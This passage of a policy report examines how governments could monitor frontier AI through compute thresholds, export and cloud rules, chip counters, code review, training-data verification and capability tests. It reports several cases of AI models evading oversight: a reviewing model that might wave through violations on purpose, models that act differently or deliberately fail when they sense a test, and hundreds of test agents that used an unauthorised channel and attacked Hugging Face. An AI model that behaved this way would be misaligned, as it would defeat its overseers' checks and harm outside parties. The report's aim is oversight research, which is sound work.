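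That is a low limit. At the 39% utilisation DeepSeek achieved, 750 H100s would need about five months to train a model like V3, 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and 11 years to reach 10^26. But the limit applies to capacity, not total computation, and better algorithms will let the same capacity achieve more. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a year's work on 750 H100s would match about 8 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods.

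Several details widen what suppliers have to find out:

- The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that operate as one system, so dividing the chips between buildings makes no difference.
- The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.
- "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. If a data centre refuses to explain who its customers are, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns, the department will presume that the supplier knew.
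- A data centre that changes customers after delivery may need a licence of its own. Centres that already exceeded the limit must obtain one within 90 days of the rule taking effect if they want to continue the service.

Suppliers must keep records of a data centre's customers and of who owns or controls those customers. Before this rule, exporters usually did not know what happened after delivery. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the supplier reports it.

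The department's legal authority over remote access is uncertain. It had earlier advised that providing computing capacity is a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. That bill would let the department require licences for remote access that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that the House has passed it, but it had not become law when the rule took effect. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, also covers remote access and could settle the question first.

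The department also maintains that some foreign rental was illegal all along. It reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as covering chips exported to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. For the Kimi K3 allegation, this means that if Moonshot rented most of a Thai data centre, the department would say the export broke the rules in force at the time. If Moonshot rented a smaller share, the export's legality is much less clear.

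### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies help regulators oversee AI developers, much as banks help combat money laundering. The companies would keep records of large computing jobs, verify customers' identities and their claims about what they are doing, protect models from theft, and cut off customers who break the rules. A regulator could then deal with a modest number of cloud companies instead of searching for every developer.

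A know-your-customer rule is the main legal tool for monitoring cloud customers. Egan and Heim, as described by Ansari, suggest that providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. Providers would not need to read the customer's code or data. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours to reach at V3's speed, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million. A customer using 5,000 chips would reach that in 29 days.

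The US came close to adopting such a rule. President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to propose one, and in January 2024 the department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could be used for hacking. It had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Ansari gives the order too much credit by treating it as a working precedent for identity checks, since the rule that would have imposed them was still only a proposal. The checks now in force come from the November 2026 export rule and concern links to restricted countries. They do not require a data centre to report a large training run by a British start-up, for example.

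Other governments have begun to collect similar information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia could compare the two figures to spot chips that had arrived but drew no power, possibly because someone had sent them elsewhere.

### What a provider can infer from its own records

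A cloud company already records the type and number of chips each customer uses, how long they run, how they are connected, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. The hardware formula gives an estimate of total compute from the chips and their running time, and the other records give clues to the kind of work being done.

Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks at nearly constant power, and the chips exchange large amounts of data to combine their updates to the model's parameters. Ansari reports that researchers have trained classifiers to recognise these patterns, using data such as records from a supercomputer at MIT, and that the classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

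That result is less useful than it looks, partly because large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are training runs, and the classifier identifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only 16% of the flagged jobs are training runs. A provider can reduce false alarms by checking only jobs large enough to approach a legal threshold. Nobody has systematically tested how the classifiers perform when a customer tries to disguise a job, and accuracy falls when the customer spreads training over several providers.

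The 95% figure is also for telling AI training from other computing. It doesn't measure how well a provider can tell training from inference, the distinction that matters for a training-compute threshold. Ordinary inference rises and falls with user demand and usually needs less communication across the whole cluster than training does. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to separate because the model spends much of its training time producing answers, which takes the same operations as ordinary inference.

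Electricity use alone is weaker evidence. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 750 of them need about a megawatt. A building's meter can easily register that, but weather simulations and molecular modelling can draw similar power. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm.

A cloud provider cannot see what a model will be able to do, and its ordinary records don't include the model's training data or design. It also can't see what the same customer runs elsewhere, so if The Information is right that Moonshot combined two providers' chips, each provider would have underestimated the size of the training run. Developers that own their data centres are outside this kind of oversight unless a law makes them report on themselves.

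### Chips that count their own operations

A chip that counted its own operations would fill some of these gaps, because the count would not depend on who owns the data centre. Ansari compares three designs.

The cheapest option uses counters already built into Nvidia's H100 chip. They record operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. They would suit a cloud company that is willing to cooperate.

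Another design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks with use and that only a licence can refill. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would add at most 400 million to a chip with 80 billion, or 0.5%. The blocks are vulnerable because they are exposed across the chip's surface.

The remaining design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The processor can count work across many chips without counting any of it twice. This design is easier to protect, but a single fault could disable the whole system, and no one has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

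Ansari argues that governments should not expect any of these designs to be unbreakable. A realistic standard is that tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find, as with the seals that international inspectors use on nuclear material. Only the design based on existing counters would have helped with the chips now in use.

### Why export law fits algorithms less well

Export law is poorly suited to restricting training methods, although it can cover knowledge as well as goods. It already restricts some technology for designing and making chips, and under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export.

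Much of the field's research is public, and US export rules largely exempt published technology and basic research intended for publication. DeepSeek's public reports, for example, describe V3's mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic. A secret method is easier to control legally but hard to track, because an engineer can take it to a new employer from memory and nothing goes missing from the old one. Officials would also need to define which methods require a licence. For chips they can use total processing performance (TPP), but a new training method has no comparable number, and its importance may become clear only after someone has tried it at scale.

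A finished model is easier to control than a method because it is a specific file, but that file can fit on a portable drive. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, at eight bits each, take up about 671 gigabytes. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control such files with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt. The rule also limited how many chips most countries could buy, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to wartime rationing.

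That control never had practical effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the department announced that month it would not enforce the rule. The department formally withdrew it in November 2026. The control applied to models but still depended on a count of compute. On McCandlish's account, it would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026.

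In June 2026, according to an opinion column in Business Standard, the department reportedly told Anthropic to cut off access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for anyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic could not comply without shutting out its own foreign staff, so the order amounted to switching the models off. After negotiations, the department lifted the restriction on Fable 5, which has more safeguards. Mythos 5 stayed restricted, except for approved partners who accept stricter terms.

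If the column is accurate, the government controlled particular models by name and treated them differently according to their safeguards, not their training compute. That is closer to algorithmic monitoring than anything in the chip rules. The columnist also says the order may have been partly political pressure, since the administration was in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. An order aimed at one company also gives other developers little idea of where the limit is. China may be moving in a similar direction, as the column says China's commerce ministry has talked with technology companies about banning exports of leading Chinese models.

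Controlling access creates records that controlling ideas does not, because a company that sells access to a model can log each account and the questions it sends. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3, using a platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. If this happened, the logs of Anthropic and its resellers would contain traces of it, but customs offices would have seen nothing. Transformer points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

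### How each approach fits these institutions

Compute-threshold monitoring can build on existing offices and records. Customs officials know how to inspect shipments, cloud companies measure chip-hours to bill customers, and the Commerce Department has a legally defined unit of computing power. Using these for safety monitoring would mostly mean asking the same companies for more information. Ansari says no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the training totals that developers declare to the EU or California. A cloud company that already counts a developer's chip-hours could confirm that developer's total.

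Export controls are still an imperfect fit for safety monitoring because they depend on nationality, which doesn't determine whether a model is dangerous. A supplier needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company training a translation system, but an American company needs none to train a model skilled at hacking on 100,000 H100s at home. Safety monitoring would require the American company's records too, and export law gives officials no reason to collect them. The controls also give companies in restricted countries a reason to hide their computing, which makes it harder to monitor for any other purpose.

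For algorithmic monitoring, export law gives officials a way to restrict a model they already consider dangerous, but it doesn't help them identify one. The June action required some knowledge of what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do, which officials could not have gotten from a customs declaration or a cloud bill. That information has to come from the developer or from people who can test the model.

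## How could a government monitor training methods, research and data?

A government could read developers' code, ask researchers to register their plans, and check which data went into a model. Most of these measures are only proposals. The main exception today is the EU, which can demand documents about how a company trained its model and a public summary of the training data. None of the best-known developers had published such a summary by January 2026.

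*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research. Scher assumes that governments have already agreed to an international halt on developing more capable AI. For some mechanisms, he also assumes that inspectors have located nearly all of the world's AI chips. He works for MIRI, which favours such a halt. He does not test the mechanisms, and he warns that some are not ready for use and that others may prove undesirable.

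A government that only wants early warning needs less certainty than this and doesn't have to convince a rival state that nobody is cheating. But many of the mechanisms for known developers could work much the same way under a national law.

Research needs its own monitoring because it can take very little compute. Scher cites an earlier study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform that many operations in under four days, and the total is below every current compute threshold.

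The number of people involved is more manageable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000. Perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to progress at the frontier.

### Monitoring known developers

The table shows how Scher's main mechanisms for known developers would work.

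| Mechanism | What goes in | Who looks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Code, experiment logs, research documents | An AI system, then inspectors if it flags something | A finding, such as that the code contains a new training algorithm |
| Resident auditors | Daily access to staff, offices and systems | Inspectors who work at the company full-time | Reports of suspected violations |
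| Registration of research plans | A description of each project | The regulator, partly with software | Clearance or questions before work starts |
| Review before publication | Finished results | The regulator, partly with software | Permission to publish, or a hold |
| Record-keeping | Meeting notes, code changes, logs of chip use | Inspectors, on request | Records to compare with the company's products |
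| Review of large training runs | All the code for a run on monitored chips | Mostly software | Whether the run uses a relevant new method |

Scher ranks automated code review first among ways to monitor known developers, because it could check a company's work without showing the code to anyone outside. But inspectors would have to confirm that the software had checked all the code, including any on machines the company had not disclosed. The reviewing model could also be unable to recognise a new method, or someone could trick it into approving one. If the model had aims of its own, it might let violations through on purpose.

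False alarms would weaken the promise of secrecy. If a company made 2,000 code changes a day and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would read 20 harmless changes every day and gradually learn a lot about the company's methods. Existing review tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code Review, look for bugs and security flaws, not forbidden research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates automated auditors as having low readiness, which it defines as having no working prototype.

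Resident auditors have a long precedent in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (two per plant, according to the draft treaty). This shows that a government can station its staff inside private companies for decades. However, nuclear inspectors check that operators follow the rules for a reactor with an approved design, while AI researchers change their methods all the time. An AI auditor would have to judge whether each change mattered, which would take nearly as much expertise as the researchers have. An auditor on site could still notice things missing from written records, such as a new team whose work nobody will explain.

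Registering research plans would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make deliberate violations harder to excuse, because a company caught doing forbidden research must have bypassed the process or been cleared by mistake. US rules already require similar reviews for clinical trials and research on human subjects, though Scher notes that these are much slower than an automated system could be. Researchers also often find things they didn't expect, which their plans would not have described.

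Review before publication limits how far a method spreads, but it doesn't stop the company that invented the method from using it. A developer that keeps its best methods secret would have little to submit, so the burden would fall mostly on universities and on companies that publish a lot, as DeepSeek did with V3. Computer scientists also often work in public code repositories, where a result may be visible long before anyone writes a paper about it.

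Record-keeping is easier to introduce than resident auditors, and companies would probably accept it more readily. But it provides weaker evidence, because the company decides what to write down. Cryptographic signatures could show whether someone had altered an entry later, but they can't reveal a meeting that nobody recorded. Inspectors could compare the records with the company's new models. If outside tests showed a bigger improvement than the recorded methods and compute could explain, the inspectors would know to investigate further.

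Reviewing large training runs looks the most practical of the six. The reviewer would check that every method in the code was already known or had no bearing on frontier AI. A secret project might test its ideas on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to train a frontier model, and large clusters are the hardest to hide. There would also be few reviews, about 30 a year for runs above 10^25 FLOP by the rough rule based on Kumar and Manning's forecast.

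This review happens only after someone has developed the method. It also can't detect a project that has enough hidden chips for the final training run, or a company that submits one version of its code and runs another. Inspectors could catch the substitution only if they could check what the chips were running.

As a cheap addition, Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports. He concedes that signatures would not stop a highly competent adversary, but more people would have to lie to hide forbidden research, and any of them might become a whistleblower.

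If AI systems take over most of the research, inspectors will need to monitor the systems' inputs and outputs as well as the staff. Many AI companies already run classifiers on their models' conversations to detect prohibited uses, such as attempts to make biological weapons. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list, but hard to prove to an outside inspector that the classifiers cover all of a company's chips. Users might also disguise their requests. But closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

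### What the EU can demand now

The EU requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep records and disclose them on request. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. An annex to the AI Act lists what the documents must cover, including the training methods, main design choices, source and selection of the data, and compute used.

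The office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, and Article 92 of the Act allows it to ask for the source code.

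That is the closest current law comes to Scher's code review, but it applies to one model at a time and typically begins with documents the developer wrote. The office has no inspectors stationed at AI companies and does not clear research in advance. Engineers and other insiders can report to it anonymously, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

### The EU's training-data summaries

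The AI Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, covering every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning:

- the total amount of each kind of data, such as text or images, chosen from three very broad ranges
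- the names of large public datasets
- the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10% by size, or less for small companies)
- whether the provider used data from its own users
- the models that generated any synthetic data, including data for distillation

The last item could be useful for safety. Under this rule, a company in DeepSeek's position would have to disclose that it had used another of its models to teach V3 to reason. The compute total does not reveal this.

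Most of the template is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of data, and they can describe private datasets in general terms unless the datasets are already publicly known. They also have to say little about licensed material. A developer could therefore buy a private collection of attack code, train a model on it, and publish an accurate summary that gave no clear sign of the danger. The Commission says the AI Office will not check whether a provider used any particular work.

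*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports on a January 2026 search for published summaries of AI models' training content. The search found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI, and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Scored against 242 criteria, the Swiss summary got 93% for transparency and Microsoft's document got 33%. In answer to a question about its use of public data, Microsoft stated that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

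Some of the missing summaries were not yet legally required, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. Newer models needed a summary at once. Enforcement has since begun, and Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its August requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks about compliance. Even if every developer complied, the summaries would give only each developer's own account of its data.

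### Proving which data trained a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check such an account. The developer gives an inspector its training data, its code and the checkpoints it saved during training. The inspector then tests whether training on that data could have produced those checkpoints.

The main test relies on a model's short-term memory for its training text. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than it predicts similar text it has never seen. The advantage then fades. For each passage, the inspector calculates

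**memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage**

and checks that the figure jumps at the checkpoint where the developer claims to have used the passage. A developer that skipped some of the declared data, or invented a checkpoint, would not produce the right pattern.

A dishonest developer might instead try to construct a false dataset that leads to the same final model. To prevent this, the protocol derives the order of the training data from a hash, a short code computed from the whole dataset. Changing a single character changes the hash and reshuffles all the data. An inspector who still suspects one stretch of training can repeat it and compare the results.

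Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion parameters. Testing 1% of the data took 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The same share of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would be about 36,000 chip-hours, or $73,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Repeating parts of the training would cost more.

The method is much better at detecting missing data than secret additions, because an inspector can't test the model's memory of a passage without knowing the passage exists. In the experiments, the memory test missed additions of 5% and 50% to one of 18 segments of training. But the additions caused unusually large changes in the model's parameters, and repeating that segment of training confirmed that something was wrong.

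Dangerous data might be a much smaller addition. Suppose a developer secretly adds 100,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each to V3's training. That is a billion tokens, or 0.007% of the total. If the developer divides training into 100 equal segments and puts all the papers in one, that segment grows by only 0.7%, far less than the smallest addition in the experiments. An inspector who repeated five random segments would have a 5% chance of including the one with the papers, at a cost of about $280,000. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address small additions. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training.

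Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close some of these gaps by recording training as it happens. Their software takes a compressed fingerprint of the model and the data at each update and adds it to a signed chain. It also repeats randomly chosen updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. Someone can later ask whether a given text was used in training without the developer having to reveal its training method.

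They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their 2-billion-parameter reference run, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The same slowdown would have added about 530,000 chip-hours to V3's training, or roughly $1.1 million. They want to make research results easier to trust, not to enforce the law. The practical version also assumes that a developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers. That may be reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard, but it is harder to assume of a company with billions of dollars at stake.

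A purely mathematical proof would avoid that assumption. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, says that proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving what a finished model computed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second to prove each training update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving one update of V3 could take up to 19 hours.

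Even a perfect proof would only show which data the developer used. A regulator would still have to decide what to forbid. Scher suggests limits on the amount of AI-generated data, on which models may generate it, or on the subjects it covers. Enforcing any of these limits would require a reliable way to classify trillions of tokens.

### Which research is dangerous?

A regulator has to define dangerous research before anyone knows what the research will achieve. Scher deliberately does not address how to do this. The draft treaty would restrict research that significantly increases the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduces the compute it needs. It would exempt work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

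That line is hard to draw for a new optimiser, for example. An optimiser is the part of the training procedure that sets how much to change each parameter after the model sees a batch of examples. Suppose a hospital research group invents one that halves the compute needed to train a model to find tumours in scans. The purpose is medical, so the work appears to be exempt. But the optimiser might also halve the compute needed to train a language model. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would then take 5 × 10^25, and a frontier developer that read the paper would benefit as much as if it had doubled its chips.

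It might also not improve language models, since results from small experiments often don't carry over to large ones. The hospital group would have no reason to test this, and no computers large enough to do so.

If the regulator judged research by its purpose, the group could publish freely and everyone would have access to the method. Restricting all research on optimisers would also affect people working on weather forecasts and speech recognition. The regulator could instead judge the optimiser by its measured effect, but someone would then have to use it to train language models of several sizes. That experiment is itself frontier research, and everyone involved would learn how valuable the method was.

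A numerical limit also permits small improvements that add up. If a rule restricted only methods that cut compute by at least 20%, ten methods that each cut it by 15% would all be legal, and together they could reduce the compute needed about fivefold.

Other fields have had an easier time because they could define danger by subject or material. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covers information about making nuclear weapons and the material for them. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Biologists know which microbe they are using before they start an experiment, but an optimiser has no comparable ingredient that marks it as dangerous.

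The draft treaty would create a permanent office to sort restricted research into two groups, one monitored and one banned. Researchers could ask where their work falls, and the office could move the boundary as it learned more. For example, it might let the hospital group continue under monitoring but hold back the paper if the optimiser turned out to work on language models. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but it gives officials a lot of discretion over ordinary science. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of defining and banning dangerous algorithmic research as medium, meaning it needs significant work. That rating seems generous, because neither paper offers a test that would settle the optimiser case.

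The problem is much smaller if the government only wants to be informed. It could require frontier developers to report how much compute their new methods had saved since their last model. Developers often measure this anyway before committing to an expensive training run, and a cumulative total would include small improvements. The hospital group would have nothing to report. The government would learn about the optimiser only when a large developer adopted it, but it would not have to guess in advance how important the optimiser was.

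### Trade secrets and leaks

AI companies would object that their methods are among their most valuable secrets. An inspector who had read the code of five companies would know the best ideas of all five and could pass them on from memory, as an engineer who changes jobs can. The risk of leaks would be greater under the draft treaty, which proposes auditors from both the United States and China. Companies in each country might have to admit the other country's officials to their laboratories. A national regulator would avoid that problem, but its files would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

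Software could do most of the reading and report only possible violations. Choi and colleagues suggest running their checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the data and the model never leave it. These arrangements could reduce the risk considerably, but nobody has shown that they work at a frontier developer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that companies with trade secrets can accept international inspections. States must declare relevant activities, and inspectors can see a site's records and interview its staff. A state can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power. To protect secrets, the treaty's verification annex allows a site to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during such an inspection. Chemical inspectors can still take samples, but AI inspectors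 who could not see the computers would learn almost nothing. This compromise would therefore need changes to work for AI.

### Freedom of speech and research

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech is a legal obstacle to rules about publication. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear-weapon information secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It obtained a temporary ban, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The case also shows that a ban achieves little once other people can work out the same idea.

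Encryption is a closer comparison because it is software with many ordinary uses. Until 1996 US export rules treated it as a military item, and licensing requirements continued after that. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may have grounds to regulate it because of what it does when a computer runs it.

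These cases suggest that a duty to get permission before publishing AI research would face a serious challenge in the United States. A duty on large companies to give a regulator confidential records would probably be easier to defend, because it would leave researchers free to publish. The government also has a narrower power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it bar an inventor from disclosing or even using an invention described in a patent application. It has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. The law applies only to inventions in patent applications, so it would not cover methods that AI companies keep as trade secrets.

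Scher also warns that governments could abuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that monitors researchers' computers could do far more harm if misused than a yearly report on training methods. This is a reason to start with the least intrusive measures and to limit them to the few companies that train frontier models.

### Cost

Scher gives no cost figures, but a rough calculation suggests that salaries would not be the main expense. If the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies each registered two projects a year and each review took four hours, the regulator would need about 24 full-time reviewers. Two resident auditors at each of ten companies would add another 20 people. Even at $300,000 per person, the total would be about $13 million a year, less than the estimated $14 million cost of renting chips for one training run of 10^25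 FLOP.

Delay could cost the companies much more. If a company had 5,000 chips waiting for approval at $2 an hour each, each day of delay would cost it $240,000. It could often use the chips for something else in the meantime, but a competitor in a country without such reviews would not have to wait. The regulator would also need staff who understand frontier research, and AI companies want to hire the same few thousand people.

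## Can test results and measures of AI progress replace counts of compute?

Test results are a better basis than compute for deciding what a developer must do about a particular model, but they arrive late, and someone still has to choose which models to test. Measures of how fast a developer is advancing can reveal progress that does not show up in compute totals. But developers calculate and publish most of these measures themselves, and the public can check very little of the evidence.

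### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and stricter rules apply to any model that can do it. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.

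Nobody can directly test whether a model can hack real systems without attacking them, so evaluators use substitutes such as copies of real software or simulated company networks. They give the model the tools a hacker would have and try to stop it from refusing, because they want to know everything it can do, including what it would normally decline to do. They run each task many times and compare the success rate with a level chosen in advance or with the performance of human experts. Someone then has to judge whether success on the substitutes means the model has crossed the threshold.

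OpenAI made such a judgement about GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach that level. It began releasing Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking ability.

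Crossing the threshold therefore limited what most people could do with Astra but did not prevent its release. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided that Astra had reached it. A company under commercial pressure could decide that the same results fell short of the threshold, which is one reason for a government to set its own.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government began to develop a threshold based on AI models' hacking ability when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order contains no compute threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials.

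The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose together which partners get early access. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

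Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass or fail them. But outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is set at the right level, and a developer may not know where it is until the government assesses a model, which makes it much less predictable than a compute threshold. The definition also covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

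It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is, a question TechTarget raises about companies that work for federal agencies or are bidding for government contracts. In late June, before the 60 days were up, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. Hashim supports the intervention but criticises the government for acting without defined standards or benchmarks. The White House had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier that month over similar concerns.

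### What tests can miss

Full test results come late because later training and better tools can change a model's abilities after a checkpoint. Thirty days of access before release is also late for a model that its developer already uses internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Staff were already using the company's most capable internal model in their work. A government that tested models only before release could not have examined these three until much later.

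A high score is good evidence that a model has a capability, provided the answers did not leak into its training data, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a hacking task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts, yet an attacker who ran it 500 times would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Attackers may also find better prompts or tools than the evaluators did.

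A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has investigated this with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this joint work demonstrated that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. This matters most for tests of loss of control, which are meant to show what a model will choose to do. Tests of hacking are also affected if a model deliberately fails them.

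In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki predicts that models will become more aware of being evaluated and trained, and that today's main methods of checking their behaviour will work less well. Tests may also miss the new capabilities he expects, because evaluators can only test for dangers that someone has thought of.

Even with better tests, a government would need some way to choose which models to test. The executive order relies on developers to come forward, but a government could instead use a compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler propose.

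### The Hugging Face breach

Tests can also cause harm, as they did when OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

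The test's score would have measured the agents' hacking ability within the test's boundaries, but the attack took place outside them. The harm came before any release, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have prevented it. A compute threshold could have applied earlier, but addressing this danger would have required a separate duty to contain the test. Realistic hacking tests need especially strong containment because evaluators give the model tools and encourage it to attack.

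California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation in the lawsuit, and no court has ruled on it yet. But if OpenAI kept records of even some of these incidents, those records would give a regulator evidence of how its models behave that no test score provides.

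### Measuring how fast a developer is advancing

A test of one model can't show whether the next model will arrive in a year or in three months. That depends on the pace of research, which could rise sharply if AI systems do more of it. Developers have proposed measuring AI's share of research work, its success on research tasks, and how much models improve.

#### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models lead under human supervision. The company reported in September that this share had risen from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. An outsider would need access to a sample of the work to check the ratings.

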